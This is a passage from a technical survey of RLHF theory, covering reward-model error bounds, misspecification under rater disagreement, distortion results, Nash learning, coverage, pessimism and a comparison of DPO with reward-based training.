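The paper's main experiments don't test how the required dataset size depends on μ. They use ten responses, a uniform μ and, by default, 20 offline comparisons. They measure how well an algorithm performs when it starts from those comparisons and then collects numerical rewards. These datasets are far smaller than the ones the theorem covers, since the first term of its size requirement is about 4,600 for a uniform μ over ten responses and ε = 0.05. The rewards in the experiments are also linear in four features, so votes on one pair inform estimates for other pairs, while the proof treats each pair as a separate problem.

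### Linear rewards and the data covariance

Zhu and colleagues bound the error for linear rewards with d features. Let zᵢ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in comparison i, and let e be the error in the estimated weights. The data covariance is

Σ = (1/n) · sum of zᵢzᵢᵀ over all comparisons

so that eᵀΣe is the average squared error in the reward difference over the compared pairs. If each response has its own feature, Σ is the Laplacian. Their Lemma 3.1 states that, for any λ > 0 and with probability at least 1 − δ,

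√( eᵀ(Σ + λI)e ) ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² )

where C is a constant, I is the identity matrix and B is a limit on the length of the weight vector. The factor γ is

γ = 1 / ( 2 + exp(−LB) + exp(LB) )

and L here is a limit on the length of a feature vector, not the Laplacian.

The factor γ accounts for lopsided votes. It equals p(1 − p) for a pair whose rewards differ by LB, so it is close to ¼ when all rewards are similar and tiny when they can differ widely. Raising LB from 1 to 5 cuts γ from 0.20 to 0.0067, which makes this part of the bound 30 times as large. γ may need to be even smaller, because each reward can range from −LB to LB, so two rewards can differ by 2LB. Zhu and colleagues use 2LB in a later theorem that covers pairs as a special case. However, the lemma applies the worst γ to every comparison, even if most pairs are evenly matched and therefore informative.

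The lemma measures error as an average over the data, so differences between rarely compared responses hardly affect it. In the example where C has probability 0.0002, suppose the scores of A and B are right and that of C is off by a full point. Only about four draws in 10,000 compare C with another response, so the average squared error is 0.0004 and its square root is 0.02, which would make the reward model look almost perfect to a developer.

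The error for a new pair with feature difference z is at most the error in the data's norm times √( zᵀΣ⁻¹z ). This multiplier is large if z is in a direction in which the compared responses rarely differed. Suppose the features are the number of correct facts and whether the answer contains code. The answers in each pair differ by one fact, and the first answer has the extra fact half the time. Only one pair in 10,000 differs in whether there is code, and the two differences are uncorrelated. The multiplier is then 1 for an extra fact and 100 for code. If the error in the data's norm is 0.02, the estimated reward difference could be off by up to 0.02 points for an extra fact and 2 points for code.

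If no pair of responses differs in some direction, Σ has no inverse, but the λ terms keep the error bound finite. In that direction, the bound never falls below C times B, however many comparisons the team collects, because only the assumed limit on the weights constrains the error.

When developers split a ranking into pairs, as for InstructGPT, those pairs come from one judgement and are not independent. In Zhu and colleagues' theorem for this method, the sample size n is the number of rankings, not the number of pairs. They also show that, with enough data, fitting a model of whole rankings is more efficient than splitting them into pairs. Their bound for the whole-ranking method is worse on smaller datasets, which they attribute to a loose analysis.

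### Connectivity and the distribution of test pairs

Most of the bounds above concern either separate scores or linear rewards. Connectivity, as Pukdee and colleagues define it, covers any class H of reward functions and any test distribution Q of prompts and responses. The formula is

λ_conn = the smallest value, over all f and g in H, of E[ (Δf − Δg)² ] / Var_Q[ f − g ]

where Δf is the difference that f gives between the two responses in a pair. The numerator is the average squared disagreement between f and g on the compared pairs. The denominator is the variance of f − g over responses to the same prompt under Q, averaged over prompts, so constants added to all responses to a prompt have no effect. A low value means that two reward functions in the class can nearly agree on the data and still disagree substantially under Q.

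For K separate scores and a uniform Q, λ_conn equals K times λ₂. In the nine-response designs above, λ_conn is 2.25 for all pairs, 1.1 for the star and 0.14 for the chain. For linear rewards, λ_conn is the smallest eigenvalue of the data covariance after rescaling the features by their covariance under Q, so a direction that rarely varies in the dataset causes less error if it also rarely varies in the test data.

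For the same dataset and class of reward functions, the choice of Q can change connectivity by a factor of about 1,000. In the three-response example with C at 0.0002, leaving out draws that pair a response with itself, connectivity is about 4 if Q is μ. It falls to about 0.0036 if Q is uniform, so that a third of the test responses are C.

Theorem 6.7 turns connectivity into a bound on error. It assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the true reward is in H, and that all rewards in H lie between −B and B. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average squared error in the reward differences under Q is then at most a constant times

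( 1 / (λ_conn · c_B) ) · [ R(H) + M_B · √( log(2/δ) / n ) ]

R(H) is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well score differences from the class can fit random labels on the n training pairs. The constant c_B = σ(2B)(1 − σ(2B)) plays the same role as γ, and M_B = log(1 + e^(2B)) is the largest possible loss on one comparison. The proof first uses R(H) to bound the gap between the fitted function's loss and the best achievable loss. It then uses the curvature of the log-loss, c_B, to convert this excess loss into squared error on the compared pairs. Dividing by λ_conn extends the bound to Q.

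The theorem helps show what the error depends on, but its bound is too loose to estimate the error's size. With B = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the constants in the proof give a bound of about 17 on the squared error for the nine-response design with all pairs, even if R(H) is zero. The squared error can't exceed 16 anyway when rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the large-sample calculation gives an average of about 0.003 if the nine responses are equally good. The bound also shrinks more slowly with more data than the typical error in the earlier results. Halving the bound's square root takes sixteen times as much data, provided R(H) falls at the same rate as the other term, whereas halving the typical error takes four times as much.

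Pukdee and colleagues then bound accuracy, the share of test pairs that the reward model puts in the right order. An estimated difference has the right sign whenever its error is smaller than the true difference, which they call the margin. Theorem 6.8 uses this to give, for any threshold k,

accuracy ≥ (share of pairs with a margin of at least k) − (bound on average squared error) / k²

up to constants, and the developer can take whichever k gives the best result. The last term limits how many pairs can have an error larger than k.

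Suppose 90% of test pairs have a margin of at least 0.5, 70% have a margin of at least 1, and the average squared error is at most 0.01. A threshold of 0.5 guarantees an accuracy of 0.90 − 0.01/0.25 = 86%. If connectivity is ten times lower and the error bound rises to 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 guarantees only 50%, while a threshold of 1 guarantees 60%.

A larger reward gap between two responses makes their order easier to learn but the size of the gap harder to estimate. With 100 votes on a pair, raters' choices give the wrong order about 16% of the time if the true gap is 0.2, and almost never if it is 2. But the standard error of the estimated gap is 0.20 when the true gap is 0.2, and 0.31 when it is 2. A reward model can therefore order responses accurately and still make sizeable errors in the gaps, and the best KL-penalised policy depends on those gaps.

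All these bounds describe the worst case, so low connectivity removes a guarantee but does not prove that the reward model is bad. Low connectivity means that the data barely distinguish some pair of functions in H, but the true and fitted rewards may not differ in that way. For example, a chain of nine responses has a low λ₂ because the fitted reward could drift from the true one along the chain, but in a particular dataset the errors may cancel. Training a pretrained network may also be unlikely to produce the functions that make connectivity low, even though its architecture can represent them.

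High connectivity is not enough either if the margins are small or the dataset is too small for the class. A developer can calculate connectivity only for a test distribution they can specify, and before training a policy, they don't know which responses it will write. In the three-response example, the choice of Q changed the connectivity by a factor of about a thousand.

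## Theory: what is learned when no single reward function fits the preferences

The error bounds above assume that some reward function gives the true preference probabilities under the Bradley-Terry formula. When no function in the fitted class does so, the model is misspecified, and more votes on the same pairs cannot correct this. The fitted reward function then depends on μ, even with unlimited data.

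Disagreement between raters can produce preferences that no single reward function fits, even when each rater's ranking is consistent. Suppose that 60% of people rank three responses to a prompt A, B, C from best to worst, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 10% rank them C, B, A. A randomly chosen person then prefers A to B with probability 0.6, A to C with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.9. No three scores reproduce these probabilities. The first two require B and C to tie, each log(0.6/0.4) or 0.41 points below A, but the third requires B to be 2.2 points above C.

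### Average win rates

Let p(y, z) be the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers y to z. Suppose that both responses in each pair are independent draws from μ, that the data are unlimited and that each response has its own score. For a pair with score difference d, the average log-loss is

− p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d)

and its slope in d is σ(d) − p. Raising r(y) raises the difference between y and every opponent, so the slope of the whole loss in r(y) is proportional to

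μ(y) · sum over z of μ(z) · [ σ( r(y) − r(z) ) − p(y, z) ]

At the minimum this slope is zero. For every response y in the support of μ, therefore,

sum over z of μ(z) · p(y, z) = sum over z of μ(z) · σ( r(y) − r(z) )

The left side is the average win rate of y against responses drawn from μ, and the right side is the fitted model's prediction of that average. The fitted model must match this average for each response, but its predictions for particular opponents can be wrong as long as the errors cancel.

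The average win rate is also called the Borda score, after Jean-Charles de Borda, who promoted a voting rule based on it in the eighteenth century. The right side of the condition is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo and notes that Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it. Those early papers assumed the Bradley-Terry model was true, but the ranking result holds without that assumption.

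If the model is true, the ranking is the same for every μ, because a response with a higher reward has a better chance against every opponent. If it is false, a response can do well against some opponents and badly against others, and μ determines how much each opponent counts. In the three-group example, the Borda scores of A and B are

- A: 0.5 μ_A + 0.6 μ_B + 0.6 μ_C
- B: 0.4 μ_A + 0.5 μ_B + 0.9 μ_C

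The difference is 0.1 − 0.4 μ_C. The fitted reward puts A above B when C makes up less than 25% of the responses, and B above A when C makes up more. C comes last either way. Solving the condition for two datasets gives these predictions:

| Preference | True probability | Fitted, μ = (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) | Fitted, μ = (0.25, 0.25, 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 56% | 39% |
| A over C | 60% | 77% | 71% |
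| B over C | 90% | 73% | 79% |

With the reward of C set to zero, the rewards of A and B are 1.23 and 0.98 for the first dataset, and 0.88 and 1.34 for the second. Suppose the reference policy generates the three responses equally often and β = 0.1. The best policy then generates A 92% of the time under the first reward and B 99% of the time under the second. People's preferences are the same in both datasets, and the rewards differ only because the second generator produces C more often.

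Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that this dependence is general. By their Theorem 2, if the best Bradley-Terry fit for some distribution μ gets even one pair's preference probability wrong, another distribution with the same support gives a different fitted reward. Suppose the fit is wrong about y against z. The proof halves the probability of every response except z and gives the freed probability to z. The average win rate of y against this new distribution is half its old average plus half its probability of beating z. The old reward predicts the old average correctly but the probability of beating z wrongly, so it can't be the best fit for the new distribution.

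The theorem also states that the reward difference between y and z changes, although its proof shows only that the difference between y and some response changes. The stronger statement is true because, when y and z make up nearly the whole dataset, the condition for y depends almost entirely on z. The new fit must therefore predict p(y, z) almost exactly, which the old fit did not.

One consequence, as Munos and colleagues point out, is that the reward model has to be learned again after a developer trains a policy, samples new responses from it and collects more votes, because the old model no longer matches the new distribution. If the model is misspecified, relearning it can change the ranking of old responses, even though no rater has changed a vote on them.

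### The closest fit on the pairs raters saw

The result on Borda scores covers independent draws only. A theorem by Pukdee and colleagues covers any way of pairing responses. Their Theorem 5.2 rewrites the expected log-loss as

constant + Z · average over compared pairs of KL( p(y, z) ‖ σ( r(y) − r(z) ) )

where Z is a positive constant, the average follows the comparison distribution, and the KL divergence is between two yes-or-no choices with the given probabilities. The fitted reward is a projection of the true preferences onto the Bradley-Terry model: it gives the closest model available, with each pair counting in proportion to how often raters compared it.

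This explains the table. Excluding comparisons of a response with itself, 69% of the comparisons in the first dataset are between A and B, and the fitted probability for that pair differs from the true one by only 4 percentage points. In the second dataset, 20% are between A and B, and the error for that pair rises to 21 points while the errors for the other two pairs shrink.

If the pairs are correlated, a reward model can fit the data perfectly even when no single reward function fits all the preferences. Suppose a team collects votes only on A with B and on B with C. Two reward differences can match two probabilities exactly, so the model fits all the data and ranks A above B and B above C. It also predicts that people prefer A to C 93% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. If the team instead compares only A with C and B with C, the fit is again perfect, but B now leads A by 1.8 points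 and the model predicts that 86% prefer B to A, when in fact 60% prefer A. The same thing happens whenever the comparison graph has no cycles, because no two responses are connected by more than one path, so the data cannot imply conflicting reward differences. Held-out pairs from the same source would not reveal the error either.

Borda scores no longer give the fitted reward's ranking in such designs, because responses face different opponents. With equal numbers of votes on A–B and B–C, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 65%, yet the fitted reward ranks A first.

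A class of reward functions that is too narrow causes misspecification even when all raters agree. Suppose all raters rank four responses by word count in the order 100, 150, 60, 20, from best to worst. The developer fits a reward that is linear in word count, using all six pairs equally often. The longer response wins in five of them, so the weight on length is positive and the 150-word response gets the top score, although every rater prefers the 100-word one. If the same raters dislike length beyond 100 words, a dataset of their comparisons between responses of 100 to 300 words would give a negative weight. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that linear rewards can reverse unanimous preferences under a broad family of losses. This reversal can't happen if each response has its own score and the compared responses are drawn independently, because a unanimously preferred response also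 has the higher Borda score.

### What the wrong reward can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much a model's users can lose when training combines their votes into one reward. They assume each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and chooses y over z with probability σ( η · (u(y) − u(z)) ). The parameter η is the same for all users and sets how reliably their choices follow utility. If a user picks a response with utility 0 over one with utility 1 in 1% of comparisons, η is about 4.6.

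The distortion of a training method is

highest average utility of any allowed policy / average utility of the trained policy

in the worst case over populations of users. With a KL limit, the allowed policies are those within a given divergence of the reference policy. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that some population gets only half the average utility it could have had.

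When each user contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (η / 2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is 2.34 for η = 4.6. The proof balances a small group with strong feelings against a large group with weak ones. Suppose 2.3% of users value one response at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values it at 0 and all others at 0.01. For η = 4.6, the first group chooses the special response 99% of the time and the second group 48.9% of the time. Every pair of responses then splits the votes evenly, so the data contain no sign of which response is special, although its average utility is 2.34 times that of the others. The logistic function flattens out, so a user who cares a hundred times as much does not vote a hundred times as reliably.

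This limit applies to all methods. The results of Gölz and colleagues for particular methods, with unlimited data and large η, are:

| Setting | RLHF or DPO | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws, no KL limit | between about η and η²/4 | about η/2 |
| Independent draws, KL limit | can be exponential in η | about η/2 |
| Correlated pairs | no bound | about η/2 |

For η = 4.6 and no KL limit, the upper bound on RLHF's distortion is D², or about 5.5. DPO has the same distortion in this analysis because it produces the same policy.

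The exponential case needs a μ that is very different from the reference policy. In an example with η = 4.6, 96% of users value response D at 0.22, E at 0 and F at 1, and the other 4% value E at 1 and D and F at 0. F makes up 99% of the dataset, so D and E are almost always compared with F. E wins 4.9% of its comparisons with F, because of the small group, and D wins 4.6% of its own. The fitted reward therefore puts E slightly above D, although raters choose D over E 70% of the time when comparing them directly.

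Without a KL limit, this mistake would be harmless because the policy would write F, the best response. But suppose the reference policy writes D and E equally often and practically never writes F, and the KL limit rules out F but allows any choice between D and E. RLHF then moves the policy to E, which has an average utility of 0.04, although D would give 0.21. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion, the ratio between these two utilities, can grow exponentially with η. They don't establish how large it can be when μ equals the reference policy, which is the case closest to InstructGPT. Their result applies more directly to a developer who fits a reward to a public dataset of other models' responses.

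Correlated pairs remove the bound altogether. The proof uses a chain of responses in which each one narrowly beats the one before but has a lower average utility. For three equally large groups of users and η = 4.6, the chain starts like this:

| Response | Utility for each group | Average utility | Win rate against the previous response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33 | |
| 2 | 0, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.33 | 51% |
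| 3 | 0.22, 0, 0.71 | 0.31 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.51, 0.30, 0 | 0.27 | 54% |

At each step, the group that liked the previous response best loses all its utility, and the other two groups each gain less than half of what it lost. Two of the three groups favour the new response, so it wins a small majority. If nearly all the comparisons are between neighbours, the fitted reward model adds up these small leads and gives the last response the highest reward. Raters shown the first and fourth responses together would choose the fourth only 44% of the time, but almost no rater sees that pair. As the chain grows, the average utility of its last response falls towards zero while its reward stays the highest, so the ratio has no upper limit, whatever the value of η. If the two responses in each comparison were drawn independently, raters would also compare distant responses, and the η²/4 bound would hold.

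Gölz and colleagues note that chatbot arenas also fit a Bradley-Terry model to votes, and that Chatbot Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often, so their warning about pairing applies to its leaderboard too. Their results are worst cases, with populations built to make the method fail, so they don't show how much utility the method loses on a typical preference dataset. The analysis also treats one prompt at a time and assumes everyone's utility is on a common scale, which votes alone can't verify.

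### Learning preferences without a reward

Nash learning from human feedback, the method that Munos and colleagues introduced, replaces the reward model with a preference model. This model takes two responses and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, it learns p(y, z) for every pair that raters compare, and it no longer matters how often they compare each pair. The developer then looks for the policy π with the best worst-case win rate:

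maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P( response from π preferred to response from π′ )

No policy can guarantee a win rate above 50%, because its rival could be a copy of it. If both sides use a policy that guarantees exactly 50%, neither can do better by switching, so the policy is a Nash equilibrium. In the three-group example, this policy always produces A, whatever μ is, because majorities prefer A to both B and C. If majorities instead prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the policy mixes the three responses. When each of those majorities is two thirds, it produces each response a third of the time.

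The distortion bound for Nash learning comes from comparing the equilibrium policy with the allowed policy that has the highest average utility. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against that policy. Gölz and colleagues bound the logistic function from above and below by linear expressions in the two utilities, and use these bounds to show that a policy with this win rate must have an average utility at least 1/D of its rival's. The argument doesn't depend on the comparison distribution, so the bound holds for any distribution that gives every pair some chance of being compared. The bound also equals the best worst case that any method can achieve when each user votes once.

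The method needs more data because indirect comparisons can mislead without the Bradley-Terry model, so each pair needs its own votes. In the finite-data version of the bound, the number of users needed for a given error therefore grows with 1/μ_min², not 1/μ_min. A real preference model also has to generalise to the many pairs that raters never compare. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that its quality therefore depends on the data distribution. They expect this dependence to be much weaker than a reward model's, but they did not test this by varying μ.

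They trained both kinds of model on the Reddit summarisation task. With Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge, summaries from the best Nash variant beat those from RLHF 59.8% of the time. They caution against concluding from this that the Nash method is better, because the comparison also depends on the quality of the two learned models, and they had not tuned the training settings of either.

The guarantee for Nash learning covers the average over all users, so a subgroup may do much worse. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends this guarantee to many groups at once, including overlapping ones. Its algorithm, GLHF, learns a single policy whose responses can depend on which groups a user belongs to, again from one comparison per user. With enough data, each group's distortion relative to the best single policy for that group is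 at most D. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to write it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and measured utility with held-out ratings. The worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08 under GLHF and 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. Both figures are far below the worst-case bounds for strongly consistent voters, though choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among open-ended texts. In their theory, the choice of pairs affects how much data the method needs but not what it converges to. Sampling pairs uniformly introduces a factor of m(m − 1)/2 for m responses. Pairing a response from the current policy with a random other one reduces this factor to m − 1, which for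 ten responses means 9 instead of 45.

### Compromise, and the choice of μ

The reward model may not be wrong to put B above A. In the three-group example, everyone ranks B first or second, while 40% of people rank A last. Nash learning would always give that 40% A, their least favourite response. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda rule rewards broadly acceptable responses and penalises polarising ones, which many developers of a general-purpose assistant might want. They also give the classic criticism that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Rankings can't settle whether A or B is better for users on average, because they don't show how strongly the 60% prefer A. Asking each rater for more than one comparison would help. Halpern and colleagues cite results that, under some assumptions about a population's structure, two comparisons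 per person can be enough to identify the types of voter in it.

This defence justifies compromise as a goal, but it doesn't justify any particular μ. If B is the right answer because nobody ranks it last, it stays right however often the generator writes C, but the reward model picks B only when C's share is above 25%. A Borda election weights every candidate on the ballot equally, whereas the weights in a preference dataset depend on what an earlier model tended to generate, the sampling temperature and the team's filtering. Usually nobody chose those weights deliberately.

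The ranking can depend on something as arbitrary as how many paraphrases of a response the dataset contains. Suppose a dataset contains three versions of A, four of B and one of C, all equally often. C's share is 12.5%, and A comes first. Adding two paraphrases of C raises its share to 30%, and B comes first. Halpern and colleagues describe a proposal to weight each response by how much of the space of possible responses is closer to it than to any other response in the dataset, so that paraphrases share one weight between them. The weights then depend on how the developer chooses to measure the distance between two texts.

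Another option is to collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. This replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. In the example, A would come first for every μ. But the labels would no longer show that B's majority over C is much larger than A's over B. And if the majorities formed a cycle, the order would depend on μ again.

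The Borda score probably has the clearest meaning when μ is the reference policy. A response's score is then the chance that a rater prefers it to a response sampled from that policy, which is a reasonable thing to improve. But the score still depends on the reference policy, so two developers with the same raters but different reference policies could rank A and B in opposite orders.

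## Theory: how gaps in coverage affect the policy trained on the reward model

Errors in a reward model's scores do harm only when a policy acts on them. Training pushes the policy towards responses with high scores, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overestimates it.

Suppose 1,000 rarely compared responses to a prompt all have a true reward of 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average about zero, but the highest estimate is about 3.2. A developer who picks the top-scoring response expects a reward of about 3.2 and gets 0. If the dataset also contains a well-measured response with a true reward of 2, at least one of the thousand almost always scores higher. If that response's true reward is 3, at least one still scores higher 74% of the time.

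A KL penalty weakens this effect because the policy then shifts some weight towards every high-scoring response instead of writing only the top one. Suppose the reference policy writes the 1,000 rare responses equally often, for a combined 1% of the time, and otherwise writes a well-measured response that is also worth 0. The errors multiply the combined weight of the rare responses by exp( 1/(2β²) ) on average. Their share rises from 1% to about 1.6% with β = 1, and to about 7% with β = 0.5. As β falls, the policy gets closer to always writing the response with the largest positive error.

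### From error on the data to error under the policy

Let e(y) be the learned reward of a response minus its true reward. We can rewrite the average error under a policy π as a weighted average over the data distribution μ, a step known as a change of measure:

average of e under π = sum over y of μ(y) · [ π(y)/μ(y) ] · e(y)

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

| average of e under π | ≤ C(π) · √( average of e² under μ )

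C(π) = √( average of (π/μ)² under μ )

The coverage coefficient C(π) equals 1 if the policy π produces responses with the same frequencies as the data distribution μ, and it is infinite if π produces a response that μ never produces.

In the earlier example with three responses, C made up 0.0002 of the data. If its score is off by one point and the other two scores are right, the root mean squared error is 0.014. A policy that always writes C has a coverage coefficient of about 71, and 71 × 0.014 gives the full error of one point. Sampling 16 responses from μ and keeping the top-scoring one is much safer, because no response can become more than 16 times as frequent as it is under μ, and the coefficient is only 2.9.

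The inequality is exact for the policy that always writes C because all of the error is on C, but it is often loose. In the selection example, if μ is uniform over the thousand responses, a policy that always writes one of them has a coefficient of 32, so the bound is 32 points, while the actual error is about 3.2.

Some papers define coverage using the largest ratio π/μ, which is never smaller than C(π)². For linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues define it using the features of the responses, so the data can cover a response that raters never saw.

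The bound applies to a fixed policy, but training picks the policy using the same errors. Let π* be the best policy and π̂ the one that scores highest under the learned reward r̂. Since π̂ scores at least as high as π*, its true loss is at most

( average of r* − r̂ under π* ) + ( average of r̂ − r* under π̂ )

where r* is the true reward. The same inequality holds with a KL penalty, because the penalty terms cancel. The first average measures how much the learned reward underrates the best policy, and a developer can control it with data that cover that one policy. The second measures how much the learned reward overrates the trained policy. Before training, nobody knows which policy that will be, so controlling this average directly takes data that cover every policy the training might produce.

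### A dataset on which the greedy policy keeps failing

Zhu and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.9 that a policy that always picks the response with the highest maximum-likelihood reward can fail at any sample size. Their example has one prompt and four responses with abstract features. These features could represent, for instance, a made-up reference that lowers the reward by one point and a worked example that raises it by 0.1.

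| Response | Made-up reference | Worked example | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| a₂ | yes | no | −1 |
| a₃ | no | no | 0 |
| a₄ | no | yes | 0.1 |

Raters compare a₁ with a₂ in n − 1 of the n comparisons, and a₂ with a₃ in the remaining one. They never see a₄, the best response. Nearly all the votes measure how much the worked example improves a response, and a single vote measures how much the made-up reference hurts it.

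That one rater has a 27% chance of wrongly choosing a₂ over a₃. If that happens, maximum likelihood gives the made-up reference a positive weight. The reward model then scores a₁ above a₄ and a₂ above a₃, whatever weight it gives to the worked example. The greedy policy therefore writes a₁ or a₂ and loses at least one point. A larger dataset does not help, because all the extra comparisons are between a₁ and a₂.

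According to the theorem, the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. The published proof covers only n above 500, because it requires the votes between a₁ and a₂ to be fairly even. That condition is mostly unnecessary, since the argument above barely uses those votes. The expected loss is at least 0.26 at every sample size, even allowing for rare samples where the paper's limit on weight size changes the result.

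The example requires that the number of informative votes stay at one as the dataset grows. If even 1% of the comparisons were between a₂ and a₃, a dataset of 10,000 would contain a hundred of them, and the greedy policy would almost never make this mistake.

### Pessimism

Zhu and colleagues analyse a remedy called pessimism, which scores a policy by a lower confidence bound on its reward. In the selection example, a developer could subtract two standard errors from every estimate. The well-measured response worth 2 points would then score higher than all 1,000 rare ones 97% of the time. But a rare response that is truly better, worth 3.5 points, would also score below the well-measured one 69% of the time.

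For linear rewards, their algorithm first fits the weights θ̂ by maximum likelihood. It then forms a confidence set of all the weights within a distance f of θ̂, measured in the norm of the data covariance Σ, where f comes from the error bound in their Lemma 3.1. Finally, it gives each policy the lowest average reward that any weights in the set allow, and it picks the policy for which this number is highest. The lowest reward has a closed form:

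θ̂ · (φ_π − v) − f · ‖ (Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ_π − v) ‖

Here φ_π is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, v is a baseline feature vector, and λ is a small positive number that keeps the matrix invertible. The first term is the ordinary estimate relative to the baseline. The second is a penalty that grows as the data cover the policy less well.

In the four-response example with 10,000 comparisons and a₃ as the baseline, an estimate of 0.1 for the value of a worked example would have a standard error of 0.02, so two standard errors below it is 0.06. With only one vote on the made-up reference, the data cannot rule out any weight that the paper allows, down to about −1.5. The lower bounds for a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₄ would then be about −1.4, −1.5, 0 and 0.06, so the algorithm would pick a₄. With fewer than about 1,600 comparisons, it would usually pick a₃ and lose only 0.1.

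Theorem 3.2 bounds the loss of the pessimistic policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ) · ‖ (Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ* − v) ‖

where d is the number of features and φ* is the average feature vector of the best policy. The first two factors are the bound on the estimation error from Lemma 3.1. The last factor is the coverage coefficient of the best policy. The coverage of the trained policy does not appear, because a lower bound that holds cannot overrate anything, so the second average in the loss above is at most zero. The theorem remains true if we replace the best policy with any other on both sides. The pessimistic policy therefore does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well.

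Whether this works can depend on the choice of baseline. Zhu and colleagues suggest the most common feature vector in the data as a rule of thumb, which in their own example is the vector for a₂. Relative to a₂, the lower bound for a₁ is 0.06. Those for a₃ and a₄ are about −1.4 and −1.3, because one vote is too little evidence to rule out that a made-up reference adds more than a point. The algorithm would then choose a₁ and lose a full point every time, whereas the greedy policy makes a mistake of this size only about a quarter of the time. This is consistent with the theorem because, relative to a₂, the coverage coefficient of a₄ grows with √n, which cancels the improvement from extra data.

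Theorem 3.10 shows that no method can improve much on the pessimistic bound. Among problems in which the best policy has a coverage coefficient of at most Λ, every method has a worst case in which it loses at least a constant times

Λ · √( d/n )

provided that d is above 6, Λ is at least 2 and n is large enough. In the proof, each prompt has a common response and a rare one, and the rare one is either slightly better or slightly worse. Raters compare each of them with a third response, but the rare one gets only a share 2/Λ² of the votes. With 3,000 comparisons for a prompt and Λ = 10, that leaves 60 votes for the rare response and a standard error of about 0.26. No method can then reliably tell whether it is 0.1 points better or 0.1 points worse than the common one. Doubling Λ quadruples the data needed for the same loss.

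*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) proves a guarantee of the same kind, in which the loss relative to a target policy depends on how well the data cover that policy. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out that this guarantee requires explicit pessimism, which makes the algorithm computationally intractable. The algorithm must search for the worst reward function that still fits the data. The formula above gives the result for linear rewards, but there is no such formula for a neural network, so the developer would have to repeat the search for every candidate policy.

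Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that their algorithm may not be usable directly with neural networks. They extend their error bound to nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound contains a term for the reward function's curvature that does not shrink as the dataset grows. They see the KL penalty in InstructGPT as a practical substitute, although the penalty protects the policy only if the reference policy resembles the data.

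### Why DPO may need better coverage than reward-based training

Song and colleagues compare DPO with standard RLHF. They assume that the reference policy π₀ generated the compared responses, and they define two conditions:

- Global coverage requires π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) ≤ C_glo for every policy π, prompt and response. In other words, the reference policy writes every possible response with probability at least 1/C_glo.
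- Local coverage requires the same ratio to be at most C_ε, but only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most ε.

Their counterexample for DPO has three responses. Suppose the reference policy writes y₁ and y₂ half the time each and never writes y₃, and raters like y₁ and y₂ equally. DPO's loss depends only on how the policy's probabilities for y₁ and y₂ compare, so the policies

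(0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9)

all have the same loss, even with unlimited votes. The response y₃ could be any text at all. The KL divergence of the second and third policies from the reference policy is infinite, so their value under the KL-penalised objective is minus infinity.

Requiring the rewards implied by DPO to be close to the true ones in absolute terms does not exclude such policies (Proposition 4.1). If the implied rewards for y₁ and y₂ are both 0.01 too low and β = 0.1, the policy produces y₁ and y₂ about 90% as often as it should, and y₃ the remaining 10% of the time. The penalised value is still minus infinity. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO with a squared loss.

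Reward-based training avoids this trap because the best policy for a learned reward r̂ is proportional to π₀ · exp( r̂/β ). A response that the reference policy never writes keeps a probability of zero, however high its score, as long as the score is finite. If all learned rewards lie between −R′ and R′, the KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R′/β. The two guarantees are then

DPO: loss ≤ constant · C_glo · √( average squared reward error )

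RLHF: loss ≤ constant · C_ε · √( average squared reward error ), with ε = 2R′/β

C_ε is never larger than C_glo, so the bound for RLHF is never worse. For DPO, global coverage is both sufficient and necessary.

The result for RLHF depends on the limit R′. Song and colleagues concede that reward-based training would fail on the same three responses if the learned reward of y₃ could grow without limit. They consider such growth unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, whereas the rewards implied by DPO have no natural limit.

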